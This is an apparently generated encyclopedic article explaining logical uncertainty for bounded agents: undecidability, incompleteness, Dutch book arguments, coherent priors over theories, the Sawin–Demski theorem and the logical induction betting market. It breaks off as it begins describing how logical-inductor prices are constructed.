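# Logical uncertainty and the practical impact of undecidable propositions on bounded agents

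## What it means for an agent to be unable to settle a statement

A bounded agent is a reasoner or program with limited time and memory. Every such agent meets statements that it cannot settle, even when it has all the relevant information. One example is the statement that the googolth (10^100th) digit of pi is odd. The definition of pi determines the answer, but the calculation is far too long to run, so the agent can do no better than even odds. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty, about what follows from what is already known. The wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* describes it as uncertainty about computations. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it, because the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

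A longer calculation would reveal the digit of pi. For some other statements, nobody knows of a calculation that would help, and others can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms mathematicians normally use. An agent that has run out of time often cannot tell which kind of statement it is facing. Most of the ideas needed to distinguish these cases date from the 1930s.

### Theories, proofs and programs

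A formal theory consists of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones, so a computer can check it line by line. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

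The two theories that matter most here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. PA has a handful of axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. ZFC is much stronger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

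Checking a proof is routine, but finding one requires a search. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) describes the obvious strategy: alternate between looking for a proof of the statement and looking for a proof of its negation. The search eventually ends if the theory settles the statement. Otherwise it goes on forever, and the searcher never learns that it will.

### The halting problem

Proving that no algorithm can do a certain job requires an exact definition of "algorithm". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied one in the 1930s. Turing's version is the Turing machine, a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. Turing machines can compute anything that ordinary computer programs can, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable here.

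Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and input and correctly reports whether the program eventually halts on that input. No such algorithm exists, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose someone had such an algorithm. Call it H.
2. A program is a finite piece of text, so one program can take another as its input. Use H to write a new program D. When D receives a program p, it runs H to find out whether p halts when p's input is p's own text.
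3. If H answers "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "does not halt", D stops at once.
4. Run D on its own text. D halts exactly when H has reported that it does not, so H gave a wrong answer.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it pairs every program with itself, like the diagonal entries of a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top. Most accounts credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) re-examines that attribution.

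Poonen's procedure solves half of the halting problem by eventually listing every program that halts. It runs the first N programs for N steps each, prints the ones that have halted, and repeats this for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a program has not appeared yet, the list doesn't show whether it ever will.

Halting is one of many properties that no algorithm can correctly decide for all programs. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of any property of what a program computes (as opposed to how its text looks) that some programs have and others lack. Examples include ever printing a zero and computing the same function as some reference program. Some arguments about verifying AI systems start from this theorem.

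### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it five years later, is that any consistent formal theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. Such a statement is called independent of the theory. The second is that no such theory can prove its own consistency.

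A slightly weaker version of the first theorem follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem. Suppose a theory proved only true statements about programs, and for every program and input proved either "this halts" or "this does not halt". The day-and-night search would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so a theory that proves only true statements about programs must leave at least one statement of this kind open. Poonen points out that it must leave infinitely many open, because if there were only finitely many, an algorithm could store their answers in a table and still solve the halting problem. An algorithm can also compute a specific example of an open statement from a description of the axioms.

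Both theorems concern particular theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the common reading that some truths are unprovable in any theory. Adding an independent sentence to a theory as a new axiom makes it provable in one line, though the enlarged theory has independent sentences of its own. Some useful theories are complete, and an algorithm can decide every question in them. Examples include whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and the standard first-order forms of Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of the real numbers.

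The consistency of ZFC is the usual example of an independent sentence. A program can list the theorems of ZFC one after another and halt if it finds a contradiction. "ZFC is consistent" is then equivalent to "this program never halts". If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that sentence, and it cannot refute it either, provided that it proves no false claim that some program halts. The continuum hypothesis, a different kind of example, is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in 1940 that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove it.

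### Intractable, open and independent

Whether a given 600-digit number is the product of two primes is an example of an intractable question. The agent can quickly test whether the number is itself prime, but if it isn't, the agent has to find out how it factors. It could try every possible divisor up to the square root, but there are about 10^300 of them. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but still more than the agent can carry out. The agent knows in advance that an answer exists, has a procedure that would find it, and can put an upper limit on the computation required, but it doesn't have the resources to finish.

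An agent has much less information about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Exame's *O 'meme' matemático que já consumiu gerações de pesquisadores* (2026) gives the example of 10, which goes to 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Every starting number anyone has tried reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do. In late November 2026, Evans still counted the conjecture among problems that are easy to state and hard to prove (*Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, 2026).

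The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two, is in the same position. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that some gap below 70 million recurs infinitely often, and by 2014 mathematicians had lowered the bound to 246. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), it fell in 2026 to 240, 212 and then 186, the last with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Proving the conjecture requires lowering the bound to 2. Nobody has a procedure that is certain to settle either conjecture, and nobody knows whether a proof or refutation from the standard axioms exists.

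If a sentence is independent of a theory, the theory can neither prove nor refute it. An agent that knows this can stop searching and either adopt a further axiom or leave the sentence undecided. The agent can only learn this from a proof about the theory, of the kind that Gödel and Cohen gave, and not from a failed search for a proof inside it.

Intractable questions, open questions and independent sentences all look alike during a proof search, because the agent sees only that it has not yet found a proof. The agent can distinguish an intractable question from the others if it knows beforehand that some finite computation would answer the question. It cannot tell an open question and an independent sentence apart until somebody proves something about them. A sentence can be both, since "open" describes the state of someone's knowledge and "independent" describes how a sentence relates to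 a set of axioms. The continuum hypothesis, for example, was an open question until Cohen completed the proof that it is independent of the standard axioms of set theory.

Until November 2026, nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was independent of ZFC. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable proofs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified it a day later. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human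 yet fully understands it. An agent that had searched every proof of up to a million lines would not have found this one, and would have had no grounds for concluding that no proof existed.

A machine check can also be wrong because of a bug in the checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, posted an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), he then noticed that the same method made Lean accept a false statement. The bug was in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and the developers fixed it within days. The certifiers of the Riemann proof ran several independent checkers, so a similar error is much less likely there.

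### Two meanings of "undecidable"

Mathematicians use "undecidable" in different senses for decision problems, such as the halting problem, and for single sentences, such as the continuum hypothesis. A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input. It is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the family correctly. A sentence is undecidable relative to a set of axioms if those axioms neither prove nor refute it. Poonen notes that modern writers mostly keep "undecidable" for families and call single sentences "independent".

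A single question cannot be undecidable in the sense that applies to families of questions. For the twin prime conjecture, one program can print "yes" and another "no", and one of them is correct. Nobody knows which, but the definition requires only that a correct algorithm exist. The same argument works for any finite list of questions, so only an infinite family can be undecidable. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with an appendix on the subject, explains that n questions have 2^n possible answer sheets, that a short program can print each of them, and that one of those programs gets every answer right.

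An agent with a finite lifetime meets only finitely many questions, and any finite set of questions is trivially decidable because some lookup table lists the right answers. This is no use to an agent that doesn't know which table is correct. The halting theorem rules out a general method that the agent could rely on before seeing the questions. In a particular case, the agent is stuck because the proof is too long, has not been found, or does not exist in the theory it is using.

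An agent may also be unable to settle a statement that belongs to a decidable infinite family. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example from quantum physics. The system is a square grid of particles with an energy term for each neighbouring pair. It is "frustration-free" if, on grids of every size, a single state minimises all the terms at once. Testing a grid of any one size takes only finite linear algebra. Shiraishi proves that once the number d of dimensions needed to describe each particle is fixed, there is a cutoff size L(d) such that any system that passes the test at that size passes at every size. Infinitely many systems share the same d, and one finite test settles each of them, so the problem is decidable.

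Shiraishi then uses a tiling puzzle to translate the machine that searches for contradictions in ZFC into a system that is frustration-free if and only if the machine never halts. If ZFC is consistent, this system is frustration-free and ZFC cannot prove it. The two results are compatible because no algorithm computes the cutoff for every d. For this system's d, ZFC proves that a cutoff exists but cannot prove that any specific number is a cutoff. The decision algorithm exists in the same sense as the program that prints the right answer to the twin prime question.

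### What a finite computation can reveal

Logicians also sort sentences by the kind of evidence that could settle them. A Σ1 sentence (read "sigma-one") says that some number passes a given check, where the check is a finite computation. The standard example is "this program halts", which means that the program has stopped after some number of steps. A true Σ1 sentence is always provable, even in PA, because the record of the successful run serves as the proof, but a false one may have no refutation.

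A Π1 sentence ("pi-one") has the form "every number passes a given computable check". Examples include "this program never halts", the consistency of ZFC, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A single counterexample is always enough to refute a false Π1 sentence, but a true one may have no proof.

It follows that a Π1 sentence independent of ZFC must be true, since ZFC would refute it if it were false. Poonen illustrates this with a polynomial equation that one could in principle write down, which has no whole-number solutions even though ZFC cannot prove this. The argument above is not a ZFC proof that the equation has no solutions, because it assumes that ZFC is consistent and proves only true theorems about whole numbers, and ZFC cannot prove that assumption. An agent that accepts the conclusion is trusting its axioms further than they can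 justify.

The Collatz conjecture is a Π2 ("pi-two") sentence: for every starting number, there is some number of steps after which the sequence reaches 1. It could be true or false without any finite computation showing which. The sequence from a counterexample might enter a loop that excludes 1, which an agent would eventually notice, or it might climb forever, which no amount of watching would confirm. Kumar's invalid disproof claimed to show that a counterexample exists without naming one. The continuum hypothesis lies outside this scheme because it concerns arbitrary infinite sets, and no run of any program would count for or against it.

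All the questions about programs and numbers have bounded versions that are resolvable. For any program and any N, we can find out whether the program halts within N steps by running it for N steps. We can find out whether a starting number reaches 1 within N steps in the same way. Even the consistency of ZFC has a resolvable bounded version, "no proof of a contradiction in ZFC is shorter than N symbols", because there are only finitely many strings that short to check. Some people hold that only questions of this kind ever matter in practice.

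The bounded answer does not always settle the original question. A program that is still running after N steps may halt at step N + 1, and no algorithm can supply, for every program, an N large enough to make the answer final, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Physical computers are a partial exception because their memory is finite. A machine with m bits of total state and no outside input has at most 2^m configurations, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps, it has repeated one and will loop forever. The halting question for such a machine is therefore decidable, but with a single kilobyte of memory the bound is already about 10^2466 steps, far more than any agent could wait for.

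## Why ordinary probability theory does not cover unproved statements

An agent that gives even odds on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd violates the rules of probability. Under those rules, every logical truth has probability 1, every logical falsehood has probability 0, and the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probability that both hold. A statement therefore can't be more probable than its consequences, so an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem. One of the two statements "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" is a theorem, because calculating the digit would prove it. The agent must give that statement probability 1 and the other probability 0.

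Pettigrew (2020) gives a much smaller example in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A student who has just learned truth tables has to find out whether Peirce's law, "((p → q) → p) → p", is true whatever p and q stand for. The table has four rows. It seems reasonable for the student to start out unsure and grow more confident as each row comes out true, but ordinary probability theory requires the student to be certain of the law before writing anything down.

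People first applied the theory to cases such as judging a coin from twenty tosses, where the logical relations are obvious, so nobody noticed much of a problem. There are also serious arguments for the rules, and anyone who wants to relax them has to say where those arguments go wrong.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument, made by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. They should be willing to pay $5.90 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains, and $5.90 for a bet that returns $10 if it stays dry. If they buy both, they pay $11.80 and collect $10, so they lose $1.80 whether or not it rains.

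In Pettigrew's presentation the argument needs three premises:

1. An agent with degree of belief p in a statement must be willing to pay any amount below p × S for a bet that returns S if the statement is true and nothing otherwise.
2. An agent is irrational if its beliefs commit it to bets that, taken together, lose money in every possible world. It would have done better in all of those worlds by refusing the bets.
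3. The possible worlds are exactly the ones that logic allows.

Each possible world assigns every statement a value of 1 (true) or 0 (false). De Finetti showed that an agent is safe from a Dutch book exactly when its beliefs are a weighted average of these assignments. If the worlds are the logically possible ones, the weighted averages are exactly the beliefs that obey the rules of probability.

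The same reasoning applies to the digit of pi. If the digit is odd, it is odd in every world where the theorems of arithmetic hold. An agent that assigns 50% probability to each parity will pay $4.90 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is even, and it will lose $4.90 in every such world. If the digit is even, a bookmaker can guarantee the same loss by selling the agent the opposite bet.

But the bookmaker has to know which bet to sell. In the rain example, the bookmaker needs no weather forecast, and the customer can discover the trap by adding two numbers. In the pi example, only someone who has already computed the digit can see that the loss is certain. The premise about possible worlds therefore assumes that the agent can do all the logic, when the argument was supposed to show that rationality requires this.

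A newer argument by James Joyce uses accuracy instead of money and has the same gap. Suppose a statement is true in every logically possible world, and we measure inaccuracy by squared error. A belief of 0.5 in the statement then scores 0.25 in every world, while a belief of 1 scores 0. The agent can know that a better belief exists without being able to tell whether it is 1 or 0.

### Bets on thinking: Savage, Good and Hacking

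Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, observed that someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by computing the digit. This holds even when the computation costs more than the prize, because the theory doesn't account for that cost. Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* opens with Savage's remark.

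The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". One of his examples was chess, where a player's estimate of the chance of winning shifts during analysis although no piece has moved. This describes what people do, but it makes coherence a goal for the end of inquiry rather than a requirement at every moment. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), objects that a model of this type gives almost no guidance. When the agent learns that hypothesis H entails evidence E, it must set the probability of E given H to 1 and then adjust its other beliefs to fit. It can always do this in a way that raises its confidence in H, and also in a way that lowers it.

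Hacking kept the Dutch book argument but changed the set of worlds it considers. A world is "personally possible" for an agent if the agent has not yet ruled it out by observation or reasoning. An agent that has never worked through Euclid's proof might not have ruled out a world with finitely many primes. A set of bets shows the agent to be irrational only if the bets lose in every personally possible world.

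Pettigrew works out which probability rules remain. If sentence C is in fact "A or B", but an agent has not looked at the structure of the three sentences, all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, and the agent may assign the sentences any probabilities. Once the agent notices that C means "A or B", four combinations remain, and its probability for C must be at least as high as its probability for either A or B, and no higher than their sum. If it then learns that A and B exclude each other, three combinations remain and the probability of C must equal the sum.

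Sinan Dogramaci worries that such a standard is empty, because any statement might be one that somebody has not ruled out. Pettigrew replies that the standard still constrains each individual. Someone who has proved a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it fails, and is irrational if they are not certain of it. This answers Dogramaci's worry, but the standard remains very permissive. An agent that has not computed the digit of pi may believe it is odd with probability 0.5 or 0.999, and Hacking's account does not favour 0.5. The account also does not determine how hard the agent should have tried, which depends on the value of further computation.

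### Learning that one thing follows from another

Garber came to the subject from a puzzle in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein used it in 1915 to argue for his theory of gravitation. Clark Glymour pointed out that, under probability theory, evidence that is already known seems unable to support a new theory. If the evidence E already has probability 1, the probability of the hypothesis H given E equals the probability of H.

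Garber argues that Einstein instead learned that H entails E. A logically omniscient scientist could not discover this, because they would see every consequence of a hypothesis as soon as they considered it. So the assumption of omniscience also undermines the account of ordinary empirical learning. Garber also finds it absurd that not knowing the smallest prime above a million should count as irrational when not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds does not.

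His solution treats "H entails E" as a new basic sentence with its own probability. The agent conditions on this sentence by keeping only the possibilities in which it is true and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. For example, suppose E is certain and the agent gives 0.2 to "H is true and entails E", 0.1 to "H is true and does not entail E", 0.2 to "H is false but entails E", and 0.5 to "H is false and does not entail E". The probability of H is then 0.3. After the agent learns that H entails E, only the two possibilities with probability 0.2 remain. Each is rescaled to 0.5, so the probability of H rises to 0.5.

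With other initial probabilities, the probability of H would have fallen, so the model allows old evidence to support a new theory but does not explain why it should. The agent must also still be omniscient about the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) that no approach of this kind can solve the old-evidence problem. He thinks it can be solved within the classical theory. Even if he is right about Einstein, agents still need a way to revise their beliefs after a calculation.

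### Local coherence, measured incoherence and shallow logic

In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman required coherence only within a small "local" collection of sentences that the agent is considering and whose connections it can work out. A real agent can meet this requirement, but a statement no longer has a single, stable probability, because a number that was acceptable in one collection may have to change when the agent considers a larger one.

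Another option is to accept that the agent is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate a proposal to apply their 1999 "rates of incoherence" to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. The rate is the loss a bookmaker can guarantee the agent will suffer, scaled by the size of the bets. If we scale by the total the agent pays, someone who is 60% sure of rain and 60% sure of no rain, and buys both bets at those prices, loses about 17% of their outlay. At 51% and 51%, the loss is about 2%. Agents can then compare imperfect states of belief and try to improve them. The weakness is that computing the guaranteed loss for the digit of pi requires knowing the digit.

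Seidenfeld and colleagues also discuss Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who withholds some details of a problem. A statistician who doesn't know which digit of which constant is in question can treat the digit as a random draw and assign a probability of one half to its being odd. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that this breaks the rule that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

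All these proposals keep classical logic as the standard but don't require the agent to follow all of it. Depth-bounded logics, which Marcello D'Agostino and collaborators developed, instead limit the logic itself. At depth 0, an agent may draw only conclusions that follow directly from information it holds, such as "q" from "p or q" and "not p". At depth 1, it may also suppose a statement temporarily, then suppose its opposite, and keep whatever follows in both cases. For example, to get r from "p or q", "p implies r" and "q implies r", it first supposes r, which gives r immediately. It then supposes "not r", which rules out both p and q and so contradicts "p or q", so r follows. Each extra depth allows one more level of nested suppositions. Inferences at any fixed depth can be checked in a feasible amount of time, and the depths together cover all of classical propositional logic.

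*Rational Beliefs Real Agents Can Have* (2017) proposes building a theory of probability on these logics, so that an agent must respect only the logical relations it can find at its own depth. This is more definite than Hacking's account because the depth fixes which inferences the agent must make. However, the logics cover only "and", "or", "not" and "implies", while statements about a digit of pi or whether a program halts need the language of arithmetic.

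### Coherent distributions over complete theories

Another approach is to keep all the probability rules and ask what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. A probability distribution over sentences is coherent with respect to a theory such as PA if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of provably incompatible sentences add. Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of complete, consistent extensions of the theory. A probability of 0.3 for a sentence means that the extensions containing it have 30% of the weight.

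Abram Demski described a way to build such a mixture in 2012:

1. Start with the axioms.
2. Draw a sentence at random, by a method that gives every sentence some chance and favours short ones.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat forever.

Every sentence eventually comes up, and it is added to the theory unless the sentences already there refute it. The result is a complete theory, and the probability of a sentence is its chance of being in that theory. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version that draws random programs and treats their output as lists of sentences. If a k-bit program prints only a given sentence, and that sentence doesn't contradict the axioms, the sentence's probability is at least 2^−k.

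Provable sentences get probability 1 and refutable ones get 0. An independent sentence gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because either it or its negation could be drawn first. If the process starts from ZFC, the continuum hypothesis gets a middling probability that depends on the lengths of sentences in the chosen language. If ZFC is consistent, the sentence "ZFC is consistent" is true but still gets a probability below 1, because ZFC cannot refute "ZFC is inconsistent" and the process will sometimes draw that sentence early and keep it.

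No algorithm can compute a coherent distribution for PA. If one could, we could go through all the sentences in order, adding each sentence or its negation, whichever is more probable together with everything added so far. The chosen sentences would always have positive joint probability, so they would never contradict PA or one another. This would produce a complete, consistent extension of PA that an algorithm can list, which Gödel's first theorem (in Rosser's form) rules out. The random construction can't be computed because step 3 checks consistency, and a contradiction may turn up only after an arbitrarily long search.

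### Why convergence says little about beliefs today

An algorithm can still approximate a coherent distribution. It can check for contradictions using only proofs up to some length, then repeat with a higher limit, so that its probability for each sentence converges, though nobody can say in general how long that takes.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains why convergence is a weak requirement. An approximation may give a sentence any probability until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still converge. It could assign probability 0.99 to the googolth digit of pi being a 7 until it finishes computing the digit. A bounded agent needs the probability before the computation finishes. Demanding certainty about every theorem with a short proof doesn't help, because the estimates that matter concern statements whose proofs are too long to find. Paul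 Christiano looked for a tractable alternative in a 2014 report that relaxed the consistency constraints to suit a bounded reasoner.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead impose a condition on how fast the approximation picks up patterns. They consider lists of sentences that a program can produce quickly, with the nth sentence ready in time polynomial in n. An approximation is inductively coherent if, as n grows, its probabilities at stage n behave as follows:

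- The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
- If each sentence on a quick list provably implies the next one, the probability given at stage n to the nth sentence settles down to a limit.
- If, for every n, the theory proves that exactly one of the nth sentences on three quick lists is true, the three probabilities add up to 1 in the limit.

For example, some lists of theorems can be generated quickly even though the proofs get enormously long. We can pair each theorem with two copies of a contradiction. The theory proves that exactly one of the three statements is true, so the sum of their probabilities must approach 1 along the list. The contradictions' probabilities approach 0, so the theorems' probabilities approach 1, even though the approximation hasn't found the proofs. Similarly, if two very slow programs provably always return the same answer, the approximation's probabilities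 for "the first returns 0" and "the second returns 0" become nearly equal long before it could run either program.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a version of the random construction has this property, but it is far from practical. Their guarantee concerns the stage at which the approximation recognises a pattern, and a single stage may take exponential time or worse. At stage 5, their algorithm already averages over all 2^1024 (about 10^308) possible sets of 32 random 32-bit strings.

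They also point out that inductive coherence doesn't guarantee the right probabilities for the digits of pi. With no better information, the probability that a distant digit is a 7 should be 10%, but the three conditions don't require this. Logical inductors, a later proposal, do have a guarantee of this type.

### An agent that learns only the proofs it is shown

Convergence can fail if the agent updates on proofs that someone else selects. When the agent learns that A implies B, it rules out the possibility that A is true and B is false, which tends to lower its confidence in A. Suppose it gives A a probability of 1/2, and would give B a probability of 1/2 if A were true. Learning that A implies B lowers the probability of A to 1/3. A second consequence of the same kind lowers it to 1/5, and ten lower it to less than 1/1000, even though the agent has no evidence that any of the consequences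 is false. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that a selector can use this effect to push the probability of a sentence arbitrarily far. It compares this to how someone might believe the axiom of choice less after learning that it implies the bizarre Banach–Tarski paradox.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior by Sam Eisenstat that avoids this problem. It draws sentences at random much as Demski's does, checking only for contradictions in propositional logic, but it treats the order of the draws as the order in which the agent learns things. A sentence that the agent has not refuted always has some fixed chance of being drawn next, so its probability can't fall below that chance, no matter how anyone selects the proofs. The agent's beliefs also converge to a coherent distribution.

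### Sawin and Demski's theorem

Every case of a true Π1 sentence holds, so an agent's confidence in the sentence could approach 1 as it checks more cases, even if no proof exists. Demski's construction lacks this stronger kind of convergence, since the probability it gives an unprovable consistency statement does not approach 1. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and co-authors studied distributions that have it. They required the probability of "every number has this property" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. An agent that meets this condition and is right about simple arithmetic must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, and no algorithm can approximate such a distribution, even in the limit.

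Will Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable sequence of beliefs converges to a coherent distribution and gives probability 1 in the limit to every true Π1 sentence, then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences. They obtained the result at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, and MIRI announced it in *New report* (2014).

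A self-referential sentence shows why this happens. One can use Gödel's methods to write a sentence S equivalent to "for every time t, there is a later time at which the agent's probability for S is below 1%". Looking up the agent's probability at a given time is a finite computation, so S is a Π2 sentence.

1. Suppose S is false. Then from some time onwards, the agent's probability for S never drops below 1%.
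2. "From that time onwards it never drops below 1%" is a true Π1 sentence, so the agent's probability for it goes to 1.
3. That sentence implies that S is false, so coherence sends the agent's probability for S to 0. It must then drop below 1%, which contradicts step 1.
4. So S is true, and the agent's probability for S falls below 1% again and again. Since it converges, its limit is at most 1%.

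The same argument works with any other threshold in place of 1%. It doesn't show that the agent will be wrong about an ordinary Π2 statement such as the Collatz conjecture, because S was built from the agent's own beliefs. PA cannot prove S, because if it could, coherence would require the agent to give S probability 1. A computable agent with coherent limiting beliefs must either remain unsure of some true Π1 sentences forever or become nearly certain that some true Π2 sentences are false.

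## Logical induction, a betting market over sentences

The Dutch book argument fails for unproved statements because it allows the bookmaker to use calculations that the agent could never finish. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016, revised 2020) keeps the betting argument but limits the bookmaker to strategies that an efficient algorithm can produce. A strategy beats the prices only if it can win without limit while risking a limited amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such strategy beats. The paper proves that logical inductors exist and that many properties of good reasoning follow from this one condition.

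### The rules of the market

In logical induction, an agent publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language and revises the prices each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 amounts to a probability of 75%. The agent has to buy or sell shares at its published prices. A "day" is a stage of the agent's computation, and later days can take much longer than earlier ones.

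The agent receives theorems from a deductive process, a program that releases a finite batch of theorems each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, by day n the program has released every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The agent needs reasonable prices before the proofs arrive.

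A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. On day n, a world is still possible if it is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and assigns "true" to every theorem released so far. It can otherwise violate arithmetic, so a world in which the googolth digit of pi is both a 3 and a 7 stays possible until the released theorems rule it out. These worlds serve the same purpose as Hacking's personally possible worlds, except that a definite program determines which ones remain.

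A trader is an algorithm that takes the day number n and writes out a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The formula can use all the prices up to and including today's. For example, if B implies A, then A should cost at least as much as B, so a trader might buy as many shares of A as the price of B exceeds the price of A. With A at 0.20 and B at 0.50, it would buy 0.3 shares of A. Traders face two restrictions:

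- The algorithm must be efficient, which here means that it writes the formula in time polynomial in n.
- The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the order. "Buy one share below 0.50 and sell one share otherwise" breaks this rule.

On each day n, and in each world W still possible on that day, a trader has a definite net worth V(n, W). This is its cash, plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that W makes true, minus $1 for each such share that it has sold and now owes. The trader exploits the market if both of these conditions hold:

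- Its losses are bounded: for some number B, V(n, W) is at least −B for every n and every W possible on day n.
- Its gains are unbounded: for every number M, there is some day n and some W possible on that day for which V(n, W) is greater than M.

Prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the first condition as "finite risk tolerance".

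Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader's net worth in the worst possible world falls to −$49.50 on day 99. From day 100 onwards, every share is worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader has made $0.50 on each share it holds. Its profit grows by another $0.50 each day, so it exploits the market.

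A trader cannot exploit a market just by knowing the answer to one question. Its program could contain the correct parity of the googolth digit of pi, and it could buy the winning share at 0.50 every day until the deductive process released the answer. Its winnings might be enormous, but they would stop growing once the market corrected the price. The criterion therefore permits any price for this share on any particular day, and rules out only errors that the market repeats forever.

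### A sentence and its negation at 0.60

Suppose a market prices both a sentence A and its negation at $0.60. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.20. In every possible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1.00 and keeps $0.20.

The meaning of "not" guarantees the result on the first day, so the trader does not have to wait for a theorem. The result is the same whether A is provable, refutable or independent. If A is the continuum hypothesis and the deductive process releases theorems of ZFC, no theorem will ever establish which share pays, but the trader's net worth is still $0.20 in every possible world. If the trader repeats the trade each day at the same prices, it has $0.20 × n by day n without risking anything, so a logical inductor cannot keep these prices.

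A trader that sold a whole share of a sentence and of its negation whenever the two prices added up to more than 1 would break the continuity rule. A permitted trader sells x shares of each, where x is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. At prices of 0.60 and 0.60, it sells 0.2 shares of each and makes 0.2 × 0.2 = $0.04. Its total profit is the sum of x² over all the days so far. In a logical inductor this sum must stay bounded, so x must approach 0. A similar trader that buys both shares when the prices add up to less than 1 stops the sum of the prices from settling below 1. But a market that misprices the pair for the first million days and never again can still be a logical inductor.

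Theorems create more opportunities of this kind. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every possible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

None of these traders needs to predict whether A is true, whereas most methods of combining expert forecasts require each expert to predict the outcome. In logical induction, a very simple program can improve the prices if it can detect one kind of inconsistency in them.

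### How to construct the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an explicit algorithm for the prices. It simulates the traders and chooses prices at which they cannot make much money. On each day it goes through four steps:

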